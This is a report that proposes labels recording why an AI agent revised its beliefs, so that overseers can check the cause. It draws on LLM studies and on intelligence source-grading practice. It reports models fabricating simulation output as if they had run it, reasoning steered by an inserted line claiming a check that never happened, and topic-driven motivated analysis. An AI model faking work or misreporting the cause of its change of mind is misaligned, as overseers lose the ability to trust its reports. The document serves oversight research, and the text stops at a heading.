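# Recording why an AI agent changed its beliefs, as an oversight tool

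## What a belief revision is in an AI agent, and what the label is for

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs searches and code, exchanges messages with people or other agents, and reports a conclusion at the end. Its conclusion often changes along the way. A revision label is a short record that names the source and type of such a change. The label is for the overseer, the person or monitoring system that reviews the agent's work and can correct or stop it.

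Suppose a company asks an agent to choose between two software suppliers. At 10 a.m. the agent recommends the first. At 3 p.m. it recommends the second, "after further review". The transcript of the hours between contains three possible causes: the agent opened a security audit of the first supplier, a purchasing manager wrote to it that the second supplier was the better choice, and the agent recalculated the five-year costs and found that it had left out a licence fee. Any of these could have changed the recommendation, and "after further review" is consistent with all of them.

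The overseer's next step depends on which of these changed the agent's belief. If it was the audit, the overseer should open it and check that it is genuine, that it covers the current product, and that the agent read it correctly. If it was the manager, the overseer doesn't need to check the audit yet. The overseer should ask the manager for reasons, find out whether the manager has a stake in the choice, and above all not count the agent's recommendation as independent support for the manager's view. If it was the sum, the overseer doesn't need to ask anyone outside, and should redo the sum and then look for other figures that the agent based on the wrong one. An overseer who can't tell which it was has to make all of these checks, and will more likely make none.

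*Belief Engine* (2026), a design for making the positions of debating agents auditable, starts from the problem that a transcript alone does not show why an agent's statements changed. The agent may have responded to evidence, or prompting, retrieval or text generation may merely have changed its output.

### The terms

In this report, a belief is the answer or probability an agent gives for a stated claim, such as "the first supplier meets our security requirements". This implies nothing about the agent's inner life. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), similarly defines beliefs as the probability estimates a model gives when asked, and belief updating as change in those estimates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, call belief an "engineering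 abstraction". They want a deployed system to show which commitment changed, what evidence changed it and how reliable the source was, so that someone can decide whether to keep the update and let it spread to other agents.

A belief revision is a change in the agent's answer or probability between two points in its work. Formal theories of belief change separate revision from contraction, which means dropping a belief without adopting its opposite, as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) recounts. Here, "revision" includes both, so a fall from 90% to 50% counts even though it isn't a reversal.

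Revisions come in three types:

- **New evidence**: the agent obtained information bearing on the claim that it did not have before (the audit).
- **Deference**: the agent adopted a view because someone else holds it, without having checked that party's reasons (the manager).
- **Recalculation**: the agent changed its conclusion by reworking information it already had (the licence fee).

These categories sometimes overlap, since an expert's opinion can itself be evidence. Pressure is a message that pushes for a conclusion without adding information that bears on it, such as a third reminder that the manager prefers the second supplier. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how beliefs hold up over time, similarly distinguishes revision, which is caused by external evidence, from drift, which occurs without new information. Faithfulness is how closely a stated reason matches what caused the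 output.

A revision label explains why an agent moved from one conclusion to another, whereas a citation, which many systems already produce, supports a single conclusion. Suppose the agent had opened the audit at nine, before its first recommendation, and changed its recommendation only after the manager's message. Its final report could accurately cite the audit for every criticism of the first supplier, but the correct label would still be deference. Truth maintenance systems, which date from 1979, stored the justification for each belief and tracked it as assumptions changed. Those programs derived their beliefs from the stored justifications, but a language model produces its answer by other means, and any justification it gives is further text.

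### How to measure a belief

An overseer who wants to know what an agent believes can ask for a probability, ask for an answer, or watch what the agent does. These methods can give different results. An agent might put 70% on the first supplier being secure and still refuse to connect its software to the network, either because its actual estimate is lower or because it is being cautious given the stakes.

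In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could account for all of a model's outputs about a case. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs from each of nine models: one numerical probability, two graded judgments and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. They then fitted a statistical model in which all of a model's outputs about a case depend on one hidden number z, between 0 and 1. For each decision, the log-odds of a "yes" are a linear function of the log-odds of z.

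For the strongest models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of a variable z inferred from the other outputs. For weak models it recovered a good deal less, and those models were also sensitive to wording. A rule to act above 33%, a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins two points or loses one all describe the same decision, but weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would take the bet.

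So a stated probability from a strong current model is a decent but imperfect measure of its belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' decisions in diagnosis tasks contained information missing from their stated probabilities. If a stated probability summed up everything the model had to go on, also knowing its decision would not help predict whether the patient was ill. The decision did add information in all 16 combinations of four tasks and four model configurations, though the amounts were mostly modest. Adding it cut prediction error by 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Even passing such a test would not prove honesty, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and act to match.

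An agent's stated probability can also change because of noise. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times from scratch, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had happened to produce. The probability can therefore change between two runs even when no document, colleague or corrected sum caused the change, and an agent that has to label every change will then have to invent a reason. A sensible labelling scheme would first measure how much the probability varies without such a cause and ask for labels only on changes larger than that.

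### When the action changes and the reported facts do not

Actions look like the strongest evidence of belief, since they are what the overseer ultimately worries about. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the link between belief and action in a setting simple enough to compute the right move at every step. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, moving through a 9×9 grid drawn in text. It had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, reasoned for as long as it chose, and picked one of four directions.

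The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs about its situation with probes, small classifiers trained to read facts off the model's internal activations. They inferred how much it valued each position from its choices. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move, given the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the agent made. It is zero when the action fits the belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, meaning that the agent's actions fit its decoded beliefs better. But the entropy of the decoded belief, a measure of how spread out it is, rose from 1.49 to 2.09, which suggests that reasoning made the agent's picture of the grid less precise.

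The more telling result for labels concerns how the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning. The researchers tracked this by stopping the model at many intermediate points and forcing a choice. For 46 of the decisions, they also asked six factual questions along the way: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes (2.1%). The preference moved from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct throughout in 66 of these. In three failures that the researchers examined separately, the model chose a direction in which it correctly reported a wall.

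Beliefs may still affect the model's actions. The six questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings, and a model can recalculate which route is shorter while all those facts stay the same. The count also includes only changes between correct and incorrect answers, so it misses a shift from 60% to 90% sure. The questions ran as separate queries, which may have drawn out information the model never used in deciding. The answers did carry some signal, since adding them to a forecast of whether the preferred move was about to get worse raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.273 to 0.334. These results come from one small model in one maze, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that the label has to attach to the recommendation itself, because a scheme that recorded only changes in factual beliefs would have produced almost no labels for these 682 changes of mind.

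The same study shows how such a label could record the wrong cause. The researchers inserted a line into the model's reasoning that began "Wait, I should double-check this" and went on to assert that, on another look at the grid, the runner-up move was correct, though no check had taken place. When the model's probability for its eventual move was below 70%, the insertion switched the preferred move every time, and even at 95% or more it did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Anyone labelling the change from the transcript would probably write "recalculation", when the cause was an unsupported assertion.

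Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a related gap in strategy games, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and the same gpt-oss-20b. In four of five comparisons, probes of the models' activations estimated hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models' own statements. In repeated two-player games, the best reply to the belief decoded by the probes would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time. The models also under-used their stated beliefs. An overseer who infers an agent's belief from its action will therefore often infer the wrong one.

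### Whether models move as far as the evidence warrants

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move a probability. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the agent gives "the first supplier has a serious flaw" a probability of 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, and a critical audit is four times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. The new odds are 12 to 7, or about 63%. If agents followed the rule, a label reading "new evidence: the audit" would let the overseer check the size of a change as well as its direction. A jump from 30% to 95% would suggest that something besides the audit had influenced the agent.

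Tests on older models gave little reason to rely on this. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) showed seven models part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. The average squared difference ranged from 0.06 for the most consistent model to about 0.25 for the least, where zero is perfect agreement. For six of the seven, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. The team also challenged models by simply saying that their answer was incorrect. Models should give up confident answers less readily than doubtful ones, and mostly they did, but Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite on one set of factual questions.

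Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested raw pre-trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. They measured the correlation between the models' updates and those prescribed by Bayes' theorem for the same evidence. The correlation was stronger in larger models, but every model updated too little. On the log-odds scale, the largest model in each of five families made updates between a third and a half of the prescribed size.

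Newer models do much better when they can reason or run code. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used a game of twenty questions and an invented protein laboratory in which they could calculate the correct probabilities. Without reasoning, all five models they tested there strayed far from those probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning, the three models that support it came close to exact answers in the simpler version of the laboratory, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In the harder version, which requires a numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly by reasoning alone but matched the ideal calculation once it could run code.

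In the hard version of that study without code, models recognised that they needed a simulation, went ahead as though they could run one, and reported made-up output. In a written record, this would look like a careful recalculation. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke basic laws of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law they tested. Within one conversation, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Probabilities recorded before and after a revision can therefore differ for no reason worth recording if they come from separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next, partly so that people can inspect it.

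A check on the size of each belief change is also least dependable late in a run. In the strategy games, the models' belief updates followed Bayes' rule less closely as play went on. For the beliefs that Sobotka and colleagues decoded from activations, the match fell below half its starting value by round ten of the repeated games. These models are weaker than the current best, but agents now work for far longer than ten rounds.

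### Beliefs the agent had before it started

An agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still surprise its overseer, because the rule starts from a prior, the probability the agent held before it saw any evidence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents data to analyse with code and let them choose the method. Yang kept the numbers the same but changed the story around them. In the medical task, the agents received 20,000 synthetic patient records and had to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang described the exposure as alcohol in some runs, and as COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X" in others. Two more tasks concerned vote manipulation (in the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country) and the odds of a successful attack (by China on Taiwan, Turkey on Cyprus, or between unnamed states). Before the main experiment of 1,800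 runs, Yang used 162 paired comparisons per topic to measure which propositions each agent found more plausible.

The models' conclusions followed the priors. The medical data contained a real harmful effect, which GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reliably found when the exposure was alcohol but not when it was vaccination. GLM-5.2 reported harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccination runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, since its yes-or-no conclusions changed with the story in the election task but not in the medical or military tasks.

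The story also affected how the agents analyzed the data. An analyst could make the harm shrink or vanish by adjusting for things measured after the exposure, such as follow-up visits, which is a mistake here. Claude Opus 4.8 settled on this kind of analysis in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccination runs, and in the vaccination runs it issued about four times as many commands after first reaching the correct analysis. Yang then rebuilt the data so that no real effect existed and the same mistake created a false one. With the rebuilt data, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 settled on the mistaken analysis only in alcohol runs. A different starting probability can justify a different conclusion, but it can't easily justify that reversal, which Yang treats as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to protect a prior. Telling GLM-5.2 more clearly which effect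 to estimate, and which variables came after the exposure, reduced the gap between the two stories from 88 percentage points to 54.

Yang objects that such decisions may rest on priors "neither specified in the task nor visible in the decision record". Revision labels alone would not fix this, because they mark changes and the prior existed before any change. An agent in the vaccination runs could truthfully write "new evidence: the dataset" and then "recalculation: adjusted for follow-up visits", and the overseer would still not learn why agents in the alcohol runs skipped the second step. It would help if the agent recorded its probability before opening the data, and if the record kept the analyses the agent ran and dropped. An overseer could then at least notice if the agent recalculates more often when the first result is unwelcome.

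### What a useful label has to do

A label must name the source that actually changed the agent's belief. Asking the agent does not guarantee this. *BeliefScope* (2026), which varies evidence and pressure separately to see which of them shifts a model's answer, notes that a model can cite the evidence to justify its answer even when something else helped cause the shift. Experiments are needed to determine how often stated reasons are the real ones.

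Someone must also be able to check the label without taking the agent's word for it. "New evidence" should point to a particular document that the agent opened after its earlier answer, "deference" to a particular message, and "recalculation" to the old and new working. A rule that every recalculation must come with its code and output file would catch a simulation that never ran, because it would have neither. A label that can be checked may still be false, since the audit may be real, new and relevant even if the agent changed its answer because of the manager's message.

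The label also has to change what the overseer does. A reviewer who opens every document or approves the recommendation regardless of the label gains nothing from it. In the supplier case, the label is worth recording if the overseer responds to "deference" by talking to the manager and to "recalculation" by checking the spreadsheet.

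## What intelligence services learned from grading sources and explaining changed judgments

Intelligence services faced a version of the overseer's problem long before AI agents existed. The ministers and commanders who read their reports cannot question the informant or reread the intercepts, but they need to know how far to trust a conclusion and why it differs from last month's. Many services grade incoming reports with a two-part code, which researchers have tested on and off since the 1960s. US agencies also require analysts to explain changes in their judgments, and that rule is the closest human precedent for a revision label.

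### The Admiralty Code

The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Whoever handles an incoming report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The analyst who later reads the report, often a different person, uses both grades to decide how much weight to give it. The table below paraphrases the definitions in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

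| Source reliability | Information credibility |
| --- | --- |
| A, completely reliable: no doubts, perfect record | 1, confirmed: independent sources confirm it |
| B, usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly right so far | 2, probably true: unconfirmed, but fits the other information |
| C, fairly reliable: some doubts, has been right before | 3, possibly true: unconfirmed, agrees with part of the other information |
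| D, not usually reliable: significant doubts, has been right before | 4, doubtful: unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E, unreliable: a record of invalid information | 5, improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F, cannot be judged | 6, cannot be judged |

An E means that the source has a bad record. An F means that the rater has no basis for judging the source, usually because it is new, so an F is not a worse grade than an E. A 6 likewise means that the rater has no basis for judging whether the information is true.

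NATO doctrine tells raters to consider the two scales independently. Reliable sources can be mistaken or deceived, and unreliable ones sometimes tell the truth. If a rater bases both the letter and the number on the source's reputation, the number adds no information, and a reader who treats it as a separate check will count the reputation twice.

Suppose the agent choosing between software suppliers receives two reports about the first supplier. In one, an auditing firm that has usually been right says the supplier keeps its customers' data in Ireland, but the supplier's contracts and a network test both point to Virginia. This report is rated B5, with B for the source and 5 for the information. The other report is a forum post, from an account opened last week, alleging that the supplier had a data breach in March. The post is rated F1, with F because nobody can assess the account and 1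 because a regulator's notice and a letter from an affected customer, neither of which drew on the post, describe the same breach.

A single score for overall quality would probably put both reports near the middle. With the pair of grades, a reader can see that the forum post is usable, that the audit is not, at least on this point, and that someone should ask the auditors what went wrong.

Some of the grades are hard to tell apart. On the day the post appeared, before anyone had confirmed it, it could have been graded F4 or F6. In the table, a 4 covers a possible report on which there is no other information, which fits the post. But *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) quotes NATO's 2003 wording, which assigns a 6 to new information that offers no basis for comparison. So one rater could call the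 post doubtful while another declined to judge it. On the source reliability scale, the definitions of C and D are identical except that a D source attracts "significant" doubt.

### Whether raters keep the two scales apart

Raters mostly don't judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined 695 grades that staff from two US intelligence corps had assigned during field exercises. Each grade pairs a letter for the source, from A to F, with a number for the information, from 1 to 6. As Icard recounts, the two matched in 87% of the grades, as in A1, B2 or C3. Three-quarters of all the grades were B2, and the raters never used 21 of the 36 possible pairs. The source got the better grade in 11% of cases, and the information did in only 2%.

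Some of this correlation is justified, because a source earns a B by being right most of the time, so most of its reports should be probably true. But if three reports in four carry the same grade, the grade can't help anyone choose between those reports. Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978), cited by Kelly and colleagues, found signs that raters use the source's reliability as a cue to the information's credibility and not the other way round. Kelly and colleagues also question whether raters should be told to grade the two fully independently.

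The raters in the 1968 data also departed from the instructor's answer about 15% of the time for reliability and about 49% of the time for credibility. A plausible reason for the gap is that raters see much the same record for a source but judge a report's credibility against the other reports they have each seen and remember.

People can also interpret the verbal labels very differently. Icard describes a study by Johnson in which officers translated such words into probabilities. Their answers for "probable" averaged 0.51 but ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, and those for "improbable" ranged from 0 to 0.70. Wark, however, found 90% agreement that "probably" means about 0.75, so the results vary with the study and perhaps with the exact word.

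Individual readers interpret the grades inconsistently. Samet (1975) asked US army captains to read reports with different grades about two camps and pick the camp more likely to be attacked. The captains also assigned a probability to each grade. A captain who picked the A3 camp over the C1 camp, for example, should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the captains gave the two grades being compared equal probabilities or reversed their order, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

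### How analysts read the grades

Kelly and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on readers. They recruited 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from Britain, and then repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. About 62% of the analysts already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public. Each participant saw six grades with no report attached. For each grade, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered each question twice, except the one on trustworthiness, so that the researchers could measure how much each person's answers shifted.

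A better letter and a better number each raised the ratings substantially in both groups, as intended. To find out which scale had more influence, the researchers compared pairs of grades with the two ranks swapped, such as A5 (an excellent source with an improbable claim) and E1 (an unreliable source with a confirmed claim). Analysts rated E1 as somewhat more accurate than A5, but showed no preference in the two less extreme pairs, A3 against C1 and C5 against E3. The public showed no preference in any of the three pairs.

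The answers changed when the question was about trust. Analysts then preferred the report with the better source in all three pairs, and the public did so in two, even though the question was about the information, not the source. On a review screen for AI agents, an overseer asked whether a finding is "trustworthy" may go by where it came from, and might weigh the same record differently if asked whether the finding is accurate. Accuracy ratings also predicted most consistently whether participants would use a report.

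The experiments also overturned an earlier result. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023), working with 57 analysts across two experiments, had found that people repeat their judgments more consistently when letter and number agree, as in A1, than when they clash, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues suspected that this result came from the scoring rule, which tends to produce smaller errors for judgments near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. They devised a new rule that mildly penalises extreme judgments. Under this rule, both groups were most consistent on grades that clashed moderately, such as A3, and analysts were least consistent on grades that agreed. Rescoring the 2023 data gave a similar pattern, with an average error of 0.20 for moderate clashes, 0.23 for strong ones and 0.30 for agreement.

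Neither rule settles the question. The team compared C3, whose grades agree but which people place mid-scale, with A5 and E1, whose grades clash. The error was lower for C3 in both comparisons, but the difference was significant only against E1. Anyone who tests revision labels will have to make the same kind of choice about scoring, and that choice could affect whether reviewers appear to read some labels more consistently than others.

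The public performed much like the analysts, which suggests that training in the Code makes little difference to how people read it. But analysts are not necessarily experts in the Code, and many in the sample may seldom use it. Another limitation is that participants saw only the grades, while in practice a reader also sees the report. Samet showed the captains plausible reports and found that credibility affected their judgments more than reliability did.

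### Proposals to replace the Code, and the case for keeping it

In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue that methods like the Code "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". Two raters may give a B2 for different reasons, but the reader sees only a rating that looks like a measurement. Irwin and Mandel would replace the all-purpose scale with flexible guidelines that depend on context, including a list of questions for evaluators to ask themselves. Their critique also contributed to the work of SAS-114, a NATO research group led by Mandel that studied how intelligence services assess and communicate uncertainty.

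Icard instead makes the Code more formal by adding a logic for combining the two grades. Its plausibility model ranks the possible states of the world from most to least plausible, given what the officer already knows. A message first gets a credibility score from 1 to 6 based on how well it fits this ranking. The source's letter grade for reliability then adjusts that score to give the message's final credibility score. Because people tend to lump the six levels on each scale into three, Icard also works out a smaller version with nine combinations. Its ranking of the nine matches an earlier classification of messages by whether the source is honest and whether the content is true.

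Icard starts from credibility because earlier experiments suggested that officers treat it as the main consideration and use reliability only to adjust it. Newer work by Kelly and colleagues supports this less well, since it found that the two had roughly equal weight on most measures. The 1978 work also suggests that people who assign grades reason from the source to the information. Starting with the content could still be good advice, even if officers don't naturally do it. But an overseer who sees only the final score can't tell why the B5 audit and the F1 forum post call for different follow-up.

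The Code still has defenders. The training company SANS points out that a uniform grade let the Admiralty compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. Despite the criticism, Icard considers it a strength that the scales cover two relevant dimensions, offer five levels on each, and let a rater decline to judge.

A better defence, to my mind's eye of any sceptical reader, is that the alternative to imperfect grades is usually unwritten ones.

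Readers who receive no grade still form an opinion of the source, and nobody can check that opinion if it isn't written down. Baker and colleagues could count the raters' errors only because the raters had recorded a letter and a number. Using several raters also helps. In a related task, trained raters scored whole intelligence reports for quality, and their individual scores were unreliable even after calibration. Combining the scores of at least three raters gave good to excellent reliability. These findings support writing grades down more than they support using a scale with 36 cells, of which the 1968 raters used 15.

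### When one source looks like several

A grade of 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, but a rater often can't tell whether the sources are independent. In circular reporting, a claim from one source arrives by several routes and looks confirmed.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA a series of reports, starting in October 2001, that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. In November 2002, a French official told US diplomats that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium there. According to a 2004 account by the US Senate's intelligence committee, the French assessment rested on the same documents that the United States had passed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though to a reader in Washington it would have looked like confirmation from a second government. The US government learned this only in early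 March 2003, days before the agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The CIA later concluded that the original reports came from the forgeries too, so the French statement had added no support. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence, so the forgeries did not settle what Iraq had tried to do.

Each service in that chain might have deserved a grade of B. The mistake was about how the reports were related, and a grade on a single report doesn't record that. AI agents can easily make the same mistake. For example, one agent writes a guess into a shared file, a second agent repeats it in a summary, and the first agent reads the summary and raises its probability, labeling the change "new evidence". Counting one source several times can push a probability far beyond what the evidence supports.

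The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has sourcing rules that help with this. Under Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite "the most original source" that gives the information in usable form. They should also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its access, motives, possible bias or age. ODNI strongly encourages them to summarize the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most to the key judgments and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst who tried to write that summary for the Niger reports would at least have had to ask where the French information came from.

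Two of the directive's rules would suit AI agents. Analysts must cite a source whenever a specific judgment depends on it, and they list background reading separately, if at all. An agent that opens forty documents should likewise separate the one that changed its answer from the rest. Agencies must also keep a copy, generally for at least a year, of any source that might change or vanish, such as a web page or a chat transcript. Without a copy, an overseer who follows a label to a web page may find that the text has changed.

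ODNI also has a technical specification for recording citations as data, partly so that intelligence collectors can analyse how often analysts use their material. In December 2024, ODNI issued another standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it covers services that use AI.

### Explaining a changed judgment

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains the rule on changed judgments. Three of its nine standards of analytic tradecraft are directly relevant to revision labels.

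The first standard requires analysts to properly describe the "quality and credibility of underlying sources, data, and methodologies", using the descriptions that Directive 206 sets out.

The third requires analysts to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should name "indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments". In the supplier case, the auditor's test results are information, "the supplier has not fixed this since" is an assumption, and "the supplier is unsafe" is a judgment. If an agent records that judgment as a fact, a later change of mind will be hard to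 trace.

Under the seventh standard, analysts should state whether their major judgments are "consistent with or represent a change from those in previously published analysis", or whether they are covering a topic for the first time. The explanation can be short, but analysts should avoid boilerplate and "make clear how new information or different reasoning led to the judgments". Analysts writing a daily crisis report must note any change, but need not confirm every day that nothing has changed. Analysts should also tell readers if two agencies differ significantly.

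The phrase "After further review" from the supplier example would fail this standard. An acceptable version could still be one sentence: "We now recommend the second supplier because an audit published on Tuesday found an unpatched flaw in the first; on Monday we had no security information about either."

"New information" and "different reasoning" correspond closely to new evidence and recalculation, but deference has no counterpart. ODNI treats undue influence as a breach of the standards, and analysts' judgments "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy". An analyst who suspects such influence can go to an ombuds, an independent official who confidentially handles complaints about bias and politicization. An analyst who deferred to an ambassador therefore has no acceptable way to say so in the report, and would be tempted to describe the change as different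 reasoning.

The experiments on the Admiralty Code did not test the seventh standard, and meeting it would not prove that an analysis is right. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) separates three tests: whether a product meets the tradecraft standards, whether it is accurate, and whether it makes a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds that none of them is perfect.

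### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents can use the format of the seventh standard almost unchanged, writing a sentence or two that names the cause of the change and links it to a specific earlier judgment. The one addition is that "deference" has to be an ordinary entry that carries no penalty, because an agent often has good reason to defer, for instance to a user who knows the company's budget. Otherwise agents will have the same incentive as the analyst with the ambassador.

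Agents can also grade sources and information separately, with the option of declining to judge. They constantly meet web pages and accounts with no track record, and F is the accurate grade for most of them. It would also be useful to let agents decline to name a cause for a revision, since some changes are only noise. If three-quarters of revisions were labeled "new evidence", the label would be about as uninformative as the B2 grades in the 1968 results.

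Using several raters helps less when the raters are copies of one model, because they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Human analysts bring different training and memories to a report.

The biggest difference between the Admiralty Code and a revision label is who does the labelling. Under the Code, a rater grades someone else's report, and a colleague can check the source's record and other reports on the subject and disagree with the grade. An agent can grade reports this way too, as can a second model that had no part in the work. With a revision label, however, the agent explains why it changed its own mind, and the evidence for that is mostly inside the model. The transcript can mislead readers about the reason, as it did in the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues.

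Analysts who follow the seventh standard also explain their own changes of mind, and they too can give a respectable reason that wasn't the real one. But their colleagues heard the earlier argument and can challenge the new one. The standard also requires less than a revision label does, because an analyst only has to show how the new information supports the new judgment, which a reader can check by reading the information. A revision label states what caused the change. To check that in the supplier case, someone would have to run the agent again without the manager's message.

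## Choosing the categories: new evidence, deference and recalculation

Each category needs a test so that two people who read the same transcript will choose the same label. The tests here are based on what the agent received between its old answer and its new one, and on what later discovery would make it return to the old answer.

A revision counts as based on new evidence only if the input contains something that arrived after the earlier answer and is relevant to the claim regardless of what anyone concludes from it. The security audit of the first supplier meets this condition because its findings would matter even if the auditors had recommended that supplier. The agent would undo the revision if it learned that someone had forged the audit.

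A revision counts as deference only if the input contains someone's view of the claim. An agent that deferred to a purchasing manager about two suppliers loses its reason for the revision if the manager retracts that view or turns out never to have used either supplier's product, even though nothing about the suppliers has changed.

For recalculation, nothing relevant has arrived, and the agent's old and new working differ. Only a mistake in the new working undoes the revision.

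This list deliberately omits pressure. An agent that gives in to the manager's third reminder has deferred. The record should label the change "deference" and attach all three messages, so that the overseer can see that the last two added nothing new. Experiments can separate the effect of pressure from that of evidence, but an agent is unlikely to report that it gave in to pressure.

### Where the types overlap

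An expert's opinion is hard to classify as new evidence or deference, because the opinion is itself evidence. If a good security consultant thinks the first supplier is unsafe, it probably is. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes two ways of taking such a statement. The listener can treat it as evidence for the claim, or can accept an implicit invitation to trust the speaker ("Take my word for it!"), who is then responsible for justifying the claim. A labelling scheme that treats every opinion as evidence would never use the label "deference".

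The agent can choose a label by asking whether the message states the claim itself or a fact from which the agent must work out the claim. "Their customer database had no password when I tried it on Monday" is a fact, and the agent must decide how much it matters, so the label is "new evidence", with a grade for the source. "They aren't secure" is a verdict, so the label is "deference", even if the consultant is the best in the field and the agent is right to agree. The distinction should be strict because a verdict already includes evidence that someone else has weighed, perhaps the same audit the agent read that morning. When a message contains both a fact and a verdict, both labels apply if the fact alone would not have changed the agent's answer.

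Agents can also defer to views that nobody has expressed. An agent might notice that the manager has already booked training on the second supplier's software, infer that the manager prefers that supplier, and adopt the same preference. *Dangers of deference* (2022), an online essay about the drawbacks of relying on other people's opinions, distinguishes believing what someone tells you from deferring to beliefs you have inferred from their behaviour. Deferring to inferred beliefs is riskier because the person may not hold them. The manager, for example, may have booked the training before deciding because it was cheap to cancel. If the agent labels this kind of change as deference, the record should make clear that the source is the agent's own guess about the manager's view.

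Tools raise the same question as experts, and the name of the tool doesn't settle which category applies. If a network test returns a server's location, the agent has new evidence. If a vendor-risk service returns "high risk" with no findings and the agent adopts that verdict, it has deferred, even though no person wrote to it. Jäger mentions that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but suggests that the authority of the people behind them is more fundamental, which is a reason to record who built the tool and what it draws on. If the agent runs a spreadsheet on figures it already had, the label is "recalculation", even though the output is new to the agent.

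A colleague's remark can prompt a recalculation. "Did you include the licence fee?" contains no information about the fee, but it prompts the agent to reread the quotation, which already listed it. If the colleague later writes "sorry, wrong project", the corrected sum still stands, so the agent labels the change "recalculation" and records the remark as its prompt. The record should include the prompt because the agent might not have rechecked the sum without it, and because someone who can choose which sums an agent rechecks has some influence over its conclusions. The agent must also show the old and new working, because in the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues, an inserted line about double-checking changed the model's preferred move although no check had taken place.

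Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough to change a belief. For example, the audit and a message from the head of security might arrive in the same batch, when either alone would have changed the recommendation. Discrediting just one of them leaves the recommendation in place, so anyone who tests the causes one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. The label should list both and note that the revision loses its support only if both are discredited. If the agent needed both causes to change its mind, the label should still list both, but note that losing either one is enough to undo the revision. If the head of security formed that view by reading the audit, the agent has received the same cause twice, and a forged audit would discredit both.

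### When the evidence grows and the answer stays put

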